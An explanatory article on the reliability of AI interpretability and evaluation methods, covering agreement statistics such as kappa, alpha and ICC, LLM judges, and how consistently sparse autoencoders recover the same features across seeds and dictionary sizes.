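# Test-retest and inter-rater reliability of interpretability and evaluation methods

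## What does it mean for a measurement of an AI system to be reliable?

A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it on the same thing gives the same result. Kitchen scales that show 500 grams, then 430, then 560 for one bag of flour are unreliable. Reliability means the same for measurements of AI systems, which come from two kinds of methods. Interpretability methods describe what happens inside a neural network, for example which internal signals correspond to which concepts. Evaluations score a model's behaviour, for example how often it answers correctly or complies with a harmful request. Most of the models discussed here are large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to predict text.

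Interpretability and evaluation results support claims about whether a model is safe, but they can also depend on factors unrelated to the model, such as a program's random seed or who labeled the transcripts. Medicine and psychology have dealt with this problem for decades, and AI researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary and most of their statistics.

### Reliability and validity

Validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what its users want it to capture. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes reliability as whether a measurement can be repeated and validity as whether it is correct.

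A benchmark score can be repeatable without measuring the skill it is meant to measure. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had LLM agents deal with simulated customers and change records in a database, which a program then compared with the correct final state. Some of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning only empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty agent never varies, so every run would give 38%, but that figure is worthless as a measure of skill with airline bookings.

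People can also agree and be wrong. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can all misread an instruction in the same way. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, extends the argument to simulated users: if the simulator misrepresents how real customers talk, judges who agree perfectly about the resulting conversations are still judging unrealistic ones.

A single reading of an unreliable score can't support any claim. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats consistency as a precondition for any claim of validity.

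Some authors use "reliability" for a property of the AI agent itself. Yao and colleagues' measure pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k attempts. The best agents of 2024 solved fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks, and their chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a retail task was under 25%. This shows that the agents behaved erratically, but a reliable measurement of that behaviour would still give about the same result each time.

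### The methods

**Sparse autoencoders.** An LLM splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, the model's activations. On a common view these lists pack in more concepts than they have numbers, so reading them one number at a time shows little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form:

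$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector for one token, and $h$ holds one strength per feature. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so most features are off for any given token. Each column of $W_D$ is one feature's direction in activation space, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1$, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises the total strength of the features. The analyst chooses $\lambda$ and the dictionary size, which is the number of features the SAE can learn. Training starts from random weights.

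A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are its processing units, with an edge wherever the output of one unit feeds a later one. Suppose the behaviour is completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The analyst runs the model on this sentence and on a version with other names, then replaces the signal on a single edge in the first run with the signal from the second. If the model's preference for "Mary" drops sharply, the analyst counts the edge as part of the circuit. Which edges are included can depend on the sentences used, how the analyst altered them and how sharp a drop is required.

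An SAE often has tens of thousands of features, too many to describe by hand. In autointerpretation, one LLM reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. Another LLM uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and the score measures how well it does. Van der Ben and colleagues compare four ways to compute this score. Simulation correlates predicted and actual activation strengths token by token. Detection tests whether the LLM can pick out the passages that activate the feature. Fuzzing marks tokens within a passage and tests whether the LLM can distinguish correct marks from incorrect ones. Purity checks whether the feature's strongest activations belong only to the described concept.

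A high autointerpretation score does not establish that a feature reflects anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with randomised weights. The two sets of SAEs had similar scores in many settings. Features from the random copies tended to respond to one or a few tokens, so they may be easy to describe, but they reveal little about learned computation.

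An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output against criteria set out in a prompt. It returns a label, such as "harmful", or a score, such as 4 out of 5. Judges are cheaper and faster than human annotators. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues for treating a judge as a measuring instrument and checking that it gives consistent results before comparing it with people.

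### What changes between repetitions

Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated applications of one method to one model. Inter-rater reliability is agreement between different raters, human or LLM, who label the same items. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) also defines intra-rater reliability, which is agreement between one rater's scores of the same items on several occasions. For an LLM judge, this amounts to test-retest reliability with the judge as the method.

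*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) includes checks of both test-retest and inter-rater reliability. For the test-retest check, one LLM judge scored every message in a set of group discussions three times, each time with a different seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. For the inter-rater check, a different language model scored the same messages with the same prompt.

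Running a program twice with the same seed, data and settings normally gives the same numbers, so the analyst learns little from the repeat. A reliability study therefore changes something on purpose, and what the result means depends on that change.

| What changes | Example | What a different result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Training an SAE again from other random weights | Noise |
| Data sample | Another random draw from the same collection of text | Noise |
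| Wording | A typo or a synonym in the judge's prompt | Noise |
| Text domain | Computer code in place of encyclopedia articles | Noise, or a real difference between domains |
| Dictionary size | An SAE with four times as many features | Noise, or a finer division of the same concepts |
| Analyst's settings | A stricter cutoff for keeping an edge in a circuit | An arbitrary choice, or a different question |
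| Labeler | Another clinician, or another LLM judge | A slip, an unclear instruction or a difference of opinion |

A random seed carries no information about the model under study, so any difference it makes counts as error. Differences caused by small changes in wording are almost as clearly error. Choi and colleagues alter a judge's prompt by adding typos, inserting line breaks or swapping verbs and adjectives for synonyms, and they treat large shifts in the scores as a sign that the judge is unreliable. They exclude bigger revisions, such as reordering the grading criteria, because they consider a restructured prompt a new instrument that needs its own test.

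Changes in score across domains are harder to interpret, because a feature that scores well on one collection of text and badly on another may be specific to a subject, as van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge. They could partly separate specialisation from unreliability because two of their collections, the Pile and C4, both consist of general web text. Scores were also unstable between those two, which specialisation explains poorly.

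Labelers can also differ for good reasons. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found that experts rating AI responses disagreed widely, in part because they held different views on what an AI system should do for someone in distress. Clearer instructions would not resolve that kind of disagreement. Harvey and colleagues trace annotation problems to error, ambiguity, items that nobody could label correctly, subjectivity, and the identity of the annotator. Any of these can produce the same disagreement rate, but their remedies differ.

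### Agreement on labels: kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It misleads when one label is rare. Suppose two raters read 100 transcripts and flag the ones that show deception. Both flag the same 2, each flags 3 more that the other passes, and neither flags the remaining 92. They agree on 94 of 100, but a rater who never flagged anything would agree with either of them on 95.

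Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, writes it for two labels as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of items that each rater flags. Both raters flag 5% of the transcripts, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. The rater who never flags anything gets exactly 0. Had the raters each flagged half the transcripts and still agreed on 94, kappa would have been 0.88.

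Gaps this large occur in practice. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), an LLM judge scored 57 interactions twice under an identical configuration. Its two ratings of risk level matched exactly in 88% of cases, but weighted kappa, a version that gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.16. Its ratings of policy alignment matched in 84% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.79. Kappa was probably much lower for risk level because nearly all the interactions received the same risk rating.

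Researchers disagree about whether kappa is too harsh in such cases. Its correction for chance assumes that raters guess independently at fixed rates. McHugh, writing for health researchers, doubts that trained raters do this and recommends reporting raw agreement and kappa together. Kappa also varies with the frequency of each label, so *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing values across studies. For a rare behaviour such as deception, though, raw agreement alone is a worse guide than kappa. Caban reviewed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, chosen to cover the main kinds of failure rather than at random, and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic.

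Cohen's kappa also requires the same two raters for every item. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, for ordered scores and for data with gaps. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. In the transcript example, $D_o$ is 0.06. $D_e$ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 200 (10 flags and 190 passes) differ, which is 2 × 10 × 190 / (200 × 199), or 0.0955. Alpha is 1 − 0.06 / 0.0955, again about 0.37.

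For ordered scores, alpha counts a large disagreement more heavily than a small one, so the choice of scale affects the result. For one set of ratings by four observers, Krippendorff calculates an alpha of 0.743 when the scores are treated as categories, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as evenly spaced numbers. An alpha of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value suggests systematic disagreement. In the mental-health study, the experts' ratings of how well responses handled boundaries and ethical disclaimers had an alpha of −0.203.

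### Overlap between sets: the Jaccard index

A circuit is a set of edges, and a list of an SAE's ten best-described features is a set too. To compare two sets, researchers use the Jaccard index, the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits of 200 edges each share 100 edges, their union has 300 edges and their Jaccard index is 100 / 300, or 0.33. Half of each circuit's edges appear in the other, so reading 0.33 as the share that recurred would understate the agreement. The index also falls when the circuits differ in size. A 100-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 200-edge one scores 0.5, although the two analyses do not contradict each other.

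Two sets of edges can also overlap by chance. If a model has 10,000 edges, two random sets of 200 will share about 4, which gives an index of about 0.01. An index of 0.33 is then about 33 times the chance level. Van der Ben and colleagues call this ratio the lift and report it instead of the raw index, because the chance level changes with the size of the pool the sets are drawn from.

### Spread of scores: the ICC and the coefficient of variation

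For numerical scores the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of score variance that comes from real differences between the items:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Suppose a judge scores many transcripts for harmfulness, several times each. The variance between the transcripts' average scores is 9, and the variance between repeated scores of the same transcript is 3. The ICC is 9 / (9 + 3), or 0.75. In the mental-health study the pooled ICC was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variance in ratings reflected differences between the responses. A "real" difference here is only a stable one, because a bias that a judge repeats for the same transcripts also adds to the variance between items and can raise the ICC.

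The ICC depends on the items being scored as well as the method. If the same judge scores transcripts that are much alike, with a variance of 1 between them, the ICC drops to 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25, though the judge is no noisier than before. The standard error of measurement, the typical distance between one score and the average over many repetitions, is the square root of 3 in both cases, about 1.7 points. Koo and Li warn that a low ICC can reflect such uniform items. In the discussion study, the first judge's total scores were highly repeatable, with ICCs of 0.953 for groups and 0.930 for individuals. But on some subscales, such as respect for groups, the ICC was low even though the two judges usually gave identical scores, because most messages received the same score.

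Koo and Li list ten forms of the ICC, which can give different values for the same data. Two choices between these forms matter most to a reader. The first is between consistency and absolute agreement. A consistency ICC ignores a constant gap between raters, so it can reach 1 even if one judge always scores one point higher than another. An absolute agreement ICC counts that gap as error, so anyone who applies a fixed cutoff to the scores needs absolute agreement. The second choice is whether the ICC describes a single rating or an average of several, since averaging cancels some of the noise. For boundaries and disclaimers, the mental-health experts' ICC was 0.087 for a single rater and 0.223 for the average of three.

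The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and it suits a single quantity measured several times. If five runs of an evaluation under different seeds give attack success rates of 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44%, the mean is 40, the standard deviation is 3.2 and the CV is 0.08. The same spread around a mean of 4% would give a CV of 0.8, so the statistic makes rare behaviours look especially unstable. It also has no clear meaning for scales without a true zero, such as ratings from 1 to 5. Choi and colleagues avoid that problem by first estimating the underlying quality of each item. They compute how widely quality varies among items with the same rating, then take the CV of that figure across versions of the prompt.

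### Customary labels

Researchers often translate these coefficients into words. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, label a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". It is customary to require an alpha of at least 0.800, or at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions, according to Krippendorff's textbook, as quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate*. Koo and Li call an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent. Choi and colleagues accept a CV below 0.1.

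All of these are conventions, and none came from an analysis of what a safety decision requires. Landis and Koch introduced their labels to discuss one example, two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". Koo and Li say that no standard value for an acceptable ICC exists. They also advise applying the labels to the whole confidence interval, so an ICC of 0.932 with an interval from 0.879 to 0.965 counts as "good to excellent", even though the estimate alone would be "excellent".

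## Does a sparse autoencoder find the same features when it is trained again or made larger?

The simplest test-retest check of an SAE is to train a second one on the same activations with a different random seed and compare the features the two learn. In most studies, the two sets of features overlap only partly. The amount of overlap depends on how researchers match the features, how long they train the SAEs and how many features they allow.

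### Matching features between two dictionaries

A dictionary has no natural order. Feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 9,054 in another, and reshuffling the features leaves the output unchanged. Researchers therefore compare directions. Each feature has two: its decoder direction (a column of $W_D$) and its encoder direction (a row of $W_E$), which determines when it switches on. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions:

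$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert \, \lVert b\rVert}$$

It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The quickest way to pair features is to match each feature in the first SAE with its nearest neighbour in the second, but several features can then have the same match. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with B1 and 0.75 with B2, while A2 has 0.80 with B1 and 0.20 with B2. B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.75 + 0.80 is more than 0.90 + 0.20.

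Pairing gives every feature a partner, even when the match is poor, so researchers also need a cutoff. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, count a feature as shared only if the encoder and decoder pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so "shared" features can still differ noticeably. Their data give the cutoff some support, because the cosines fell into a high cluster and a low one. But the same cutoff does not carry over to every model. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used 0.7 for GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, but 0.4 for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

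Some similarity between dictionaries arises by chance. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, note that two random directions in a 512-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of only 0.035. But each feature is matched to the most similar of thousands of candidates, and the best of 8,192 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.17. An average best match of 0.2 would therefore be barely better than chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every stability score with the score of random dictionaries. In its low-compute runs, the reconstruction error seemed to have settled while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of the random level.

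The directions in a real dictionary are not spread evenly, so a stricter baseline keeps their relative arrangement. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles between its directions but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. No rotated pair reached 0.7, so matches above that cutoff in their data are not due to chance.

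Features can also falsely appear to agree because activations often share a large common component. Directions that lean towards this component look alike whatever else they represent, and a rotation would not reveal the problem. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) grouped one language model's activations into clusters and compared the cluster centres. The average cosine between centres was 0.362, and it fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation.

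### How much of a dictionary survives a new seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters. Both were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features for each token instead of penalizing total strength. They received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. By the strict definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features.

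The researchers then added seven more seeds and compared all 36 pairs. About 35% of a run's features had no match in any of the other eight runs. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1% would have gone unmatched in all eight. Some features must therefore recur in almost every run and others in almost none. The share of unmatched features also seemed to level off above zero as runs were added, so training more SAEs would probably still have left some features unmatched.

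SAEs trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features. They had 131,000 features each, four times as many as the Pythia SAEs, so the larger model may not be the cause of the drop. On Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell when they increased the number of features or raised k, and rose with longer training.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its nearest counterpart in the second run responded to single characters inside longer words. An analyst with only the second SAE would have had no sign that the citation feature existed.

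Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured recurrence feature by feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with its own seed. For feature $i$ in one run, they counted the other 95 runs that contained a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, and divided:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

This reappearance probability averaged about 0.75. About 52% of features were stable (recurring in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (recurring in at most 5%).

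The average of 0.75 is the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because it is the chance that a feature has a match in one other run. Part of the gap may come from how a match is defined, since Gerasimov and colleagues ignore the encoder. They also let several features share a partner, but this has little effect, since one-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matched features (Jaccard index 0.978). The two studies also used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, so the rest of the gap has no single explanation.

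All these figures probably overstate how well another research team could reproduce a dictionary. Both studies used the same data in the same order for every run. So did Lim and colleagues, who acknowledge that this likely makes features easier to match.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the unstable features matter by switching off random groups of them and measuring the damage. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active on fewer tokens (about 0.18%, compared with 0.44% for stable ones). Removing the unstable features still barely reduced the quality of the reconstruction. Removing the stable features did much more harm, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced its real activations.

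Unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments. Ignoring them could still miss something important, because the damage was averaged over ordinary text, and a feature that matters only in rare situations would hardly affect that average.

The same team ran a control on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still received high autointerpretation scores. Checking whether features reappear across seeds can therefore reveal a failure that those scores do not detect. The scores also failed to detect it when Heap and colleagues compared trained and randomised models.

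Measuring directly whether features reappear requires many training runs, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict it from a single run. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M and labelled a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs, and unstable if it had a match in neither. A simple classifier then predicted the label from six statistics, such as how often the feature is active. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone.

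The most informative statistic was crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, whereas second-best matches had a correlation close to zero. This is evidence against the possibility that crowded features recurred more often only because they had more potential matches nearby.

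### Two dictionaries for one plane

A feature can fail to recur because the second SAE did not capture something, or because it represents the same thing with different directions. A two-dimensional example shows how the directions can differ.

Suppose a model stores some quantity as a point in a plane, and the points are spread evenly around the centre. Feature strengths cannot be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point. Run A learns directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and run B learns directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees.

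Take the point one unit from the centre at 0 degrees. Run A reconstructs it with its first feature at strength 1. Run B uses two features, at 60 and 300 degrees, each at strength 1. Their horizontal parts are 0.5 each and add up to 1, while their vertical parts cancel:

$$(\cos 60^\circ + \cos 300^\circ,\ \sin 60^\circ + \sin 300^\circ) = (1, 0)$$

For the point at 60 degrees, run B needs only one feature, while run A needs two. Across all points, the two runs reconstruct equally well and use the same number of features, so the training objective does not favor either one.

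Yet the nearest directions in the two runs are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5, so no features match at a cutoff of 0.7. Comparing the planes instead shows a complete match, because run B's directions all lie in the plane that run A's directions span.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They built 100 true features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. When they trained TopK SAEs with different seeds, the 80 general features reappeared nearly every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

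In GPT-2, the unstable features occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, about 59 to 65% of the space compared with 80 to 81%. The main directions of one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. Instability therefore seems to come partly from runs using different axes within a shared region.

The GPT-2 case is much less clear-cut than the plane. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so 59% is about 450 of them. A random subspace that large would capture 59% of a typical direction's squared length, so agreement between runs is less impressive than it would be for a plane. The researchers say they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

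If the account is right, an analyst can more safely report that the model represents a quantity somewhere in a set of dimensions than that a particular feature represents it, because the broader claim may hold across seeds even when the narrower one does not.

### Training length and type of SAE

SAEs need less training data to reconstruct well than to learn stable features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction with the smaller amounts was close to the reference. However, the share of features that passed the strict test, which requires a common partner and two cosines above 0.7, was 2% at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. These runs used a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features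 across a whole batch of tokens. With ordinary ReLU SAEs, the share rose from 28% to 47%.

Features had partners well before they had close matches. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings already gave the same partner for 67% of the features, but a feature and its partner could respond to different kinds of text. One feature in the small-data SAE responded to medical vocabulary, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

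Even these percentages may be too high, because the runs may have shared a seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely if the runs had started from unrelated weights.

More training does not fully eliminate the instability. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

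Differences in training may also explain why studies of the same model disagree. Lim and colleagues, working with layer 3 of Pythia-70M, found that 64% of features recurred in all three runs at k = 64 after a billion tokens. Jedryszek and Crook used the same layer and the same decoder cutoff of 0.7, but with a dictionary twice as large, and found a match for fewer than 10% of features in their standard TopK SAEs. Training length alone can change the result substantially, since only 15% of the labelled features in Lim and colleagues' own runs were stable after 50 million tokens. Sparsity can also change it. At k = 256, their stable share was 3.4%, partly because most features were rarely or never active.

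The type of SAE also affects how consistently it finds the same features. The table gives Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 SAEs with roughly equal numbers of active features per token. JumpReLU gives each feature its own activation threshold, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
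|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with strength penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, SAEs with lower reconstruction error were less stable, so a team that chose its SAE by reconstruction error alone would pick the least stable one.

### What happens when the dictionary grows

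No property of the model determines how large the dictionary should be. Researchers have found that a larger dictionary adds missing concepts and also rearranges the existing ones.

In feature splitting, one broad feature in a small SAE becomes several narrow ones in a larger SAE. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, that split into three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

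Feature absorption is hard to notice. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for words that begin with L and a specific one for the word "lion". On "lion", the specific feature may be active while the general one stays off, because the specific feature already encodes the first letter. The general feature then looks like a detector for all words beginning with L, but it misses some of them, and its description omits these exceptions. Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption probably isn't the main reason SAEs trained from different seeds learn different features, because absorption gets worse with longer training while agreement between seeds improves.

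Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to see what a larger SAE adds. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured whether the reconstruction improved. An improvement suggests the feature carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and adding the feature duplicates it.

The researchers added features from a 1,536-feature SAE to a 768-feature SAE, both trained on GPT-2. Features whose highest cosine similarity to any feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce its reconstruction error, and the researchers classed them as novel. There were 657 of these, including one for the phrase "make sure", whose closest matches in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 reduced the reconstruction error by almost 10%, which shows that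 the smaller SAE was incomplete.

The other 879 features, or 57%, had a counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Between GPT-2 SAEs of equal size, 94% of features had a counterpart. In this setting, doubling the dictionary changed the features far more than retraining did.

Larger SAEs also combine concepts. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine features can learn one for each combination and use only one at a time. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the nine combinations, even though the six separate features are more basic.

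Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of a model's activations. They rebuilt the 49,152 decoder directions of a large GPT-2 SAE from 2,304 meta-features, using about four for each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

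The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions. The researchers also gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asked it to pick the original feature from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Many large-SAE features are therefore at least partly compounds, though the meta-SAE left nearly half of the variance unexplained.

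These experiments are evidence against the idea that a large enough SAE would find one complete list of basic features. They cover only two models and no very large SAEs, and they do not show which size is right for a given task. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task.

### Whether consistency should be a requirement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, want researchers to report agreement between runs as routinely as reconstruction and sparsity. They propose a score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which is the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one pairing:

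$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,A') = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\cos(a_i,\,a'_{\sigma(i)})\bigr|$$

Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the decoder directions of the two SAEs, $n$ is the number of features in each, and $\sigma$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. A score of 1 means the dictionaries are the same apart from the order, sign and scale of their features.

They argue on theoretical grounds that sparsity can force two SAEs to learn the same dictionary. If the data are sufficiently varied and an SAE uses exactly k features per token, reconstructs the data almost perfectly and has an encoder that recovers the correct feature strengths, only one dictionary is possible. Real SAEs don't meet all of these conditions. For example, the TopK SAEs in the table above left about 11% of the variance unexplained.

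TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80, which Song and colleagues take as evidence that high consistency is achievable. But they tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to typical practice. An average can also hide poor matches. In one of their comparisons, about 17% of the 16,383 matched pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.58. A language model compared descriptions of the paired features and rated their similarity out of 10. Its average rating was 4.12 or lower in each cosine range below 0.58, and 8.28 above 0.58.

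Studies disagree on which type of SAE is the most stable. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU, but Paulo and Belrose, and later Gerasimov and colleagues, found the reverse. Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies treated rarely active features. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many such features, which matched poorly and so lowered the average over the whole dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung mention a similar suggestion about features that are never active, but nobody has settled the question.

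Paulo and Belrose instead conclude from the instability that an SAE provides one useful way of dividing up a model's activations into parts that can be divided further, rather than a universal list of what the model uses. On that view, an SAE should be judged by whether it helps with a task, and another SAE with different features may help equally well.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, object that if two runs produce different candidate mechanisms, both cannot be the true one. This is persuasive when the claims conflict, as when a behaviour is attributed to a feature for deception in one run and to a feature for fiction in another. It is less persuasive in the case of the plane, where different features accurately describe the same structure.

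The disagreement is narrower than it first looks, because Song and colleagues accept that inconsistent features can still be useful for exploration, and that a team with a one-off task may do better to use its compute for longer training than for a second seed. The two sides mostly have different kinds of claim in mind. Someone who finds a feature that helps to detect fraud can test the detector directly, whatever a second SAE would contain. But showing that a model has no feature for deception requires a complete inventory, which a dictionary that changes with the seed or the size cannot provide.

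Common features recur more reliably than rare ones when an SAE is retrained. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the average cosine similarity between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common. Many behaviours that worry safety researchers are infrequent, and Song and colleagues warn that consistency scores could lead researchers to discount rare but important features, including those for infrequent behaviours.

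### Remedies and what they cost

Some apparent gains in stability come from the design of the test. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) found that TopK SAEs trained on a vision model had a stability of only about 0.5, and proposed building every feature as a weighted average of representative data points. Brzozowski and Chung point out that all the archetypal runs started with identical decoder directions, so they already matched before training. An ordinary TopK SAE given the same fixed start was more stable than the archetypal one, with an average cosine distance between runs of 0.068 against 0.243 on the vision model. When both kinds started from random directions on Pythia-160M, the ordinary runs ended closer together, at a distance of about 0.17 against 0.35 for the archetypal runs.

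A shared seed may have inflated other results too. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the team's public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect this partly explains the good matches that one study reported between adjacent layers.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), who also criticised archetypal SAEs, propose another remedy in *Aligned Training*. They force the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1, so the direction that detects a feature cannot drift away from the one it writes. They tested this constraint on two model families. On Gemma 2 2B, it made dictionaries from different seeds more alike throughout training. The constraint also nearly eliminated features that are never active, and it adds no settings to tune.

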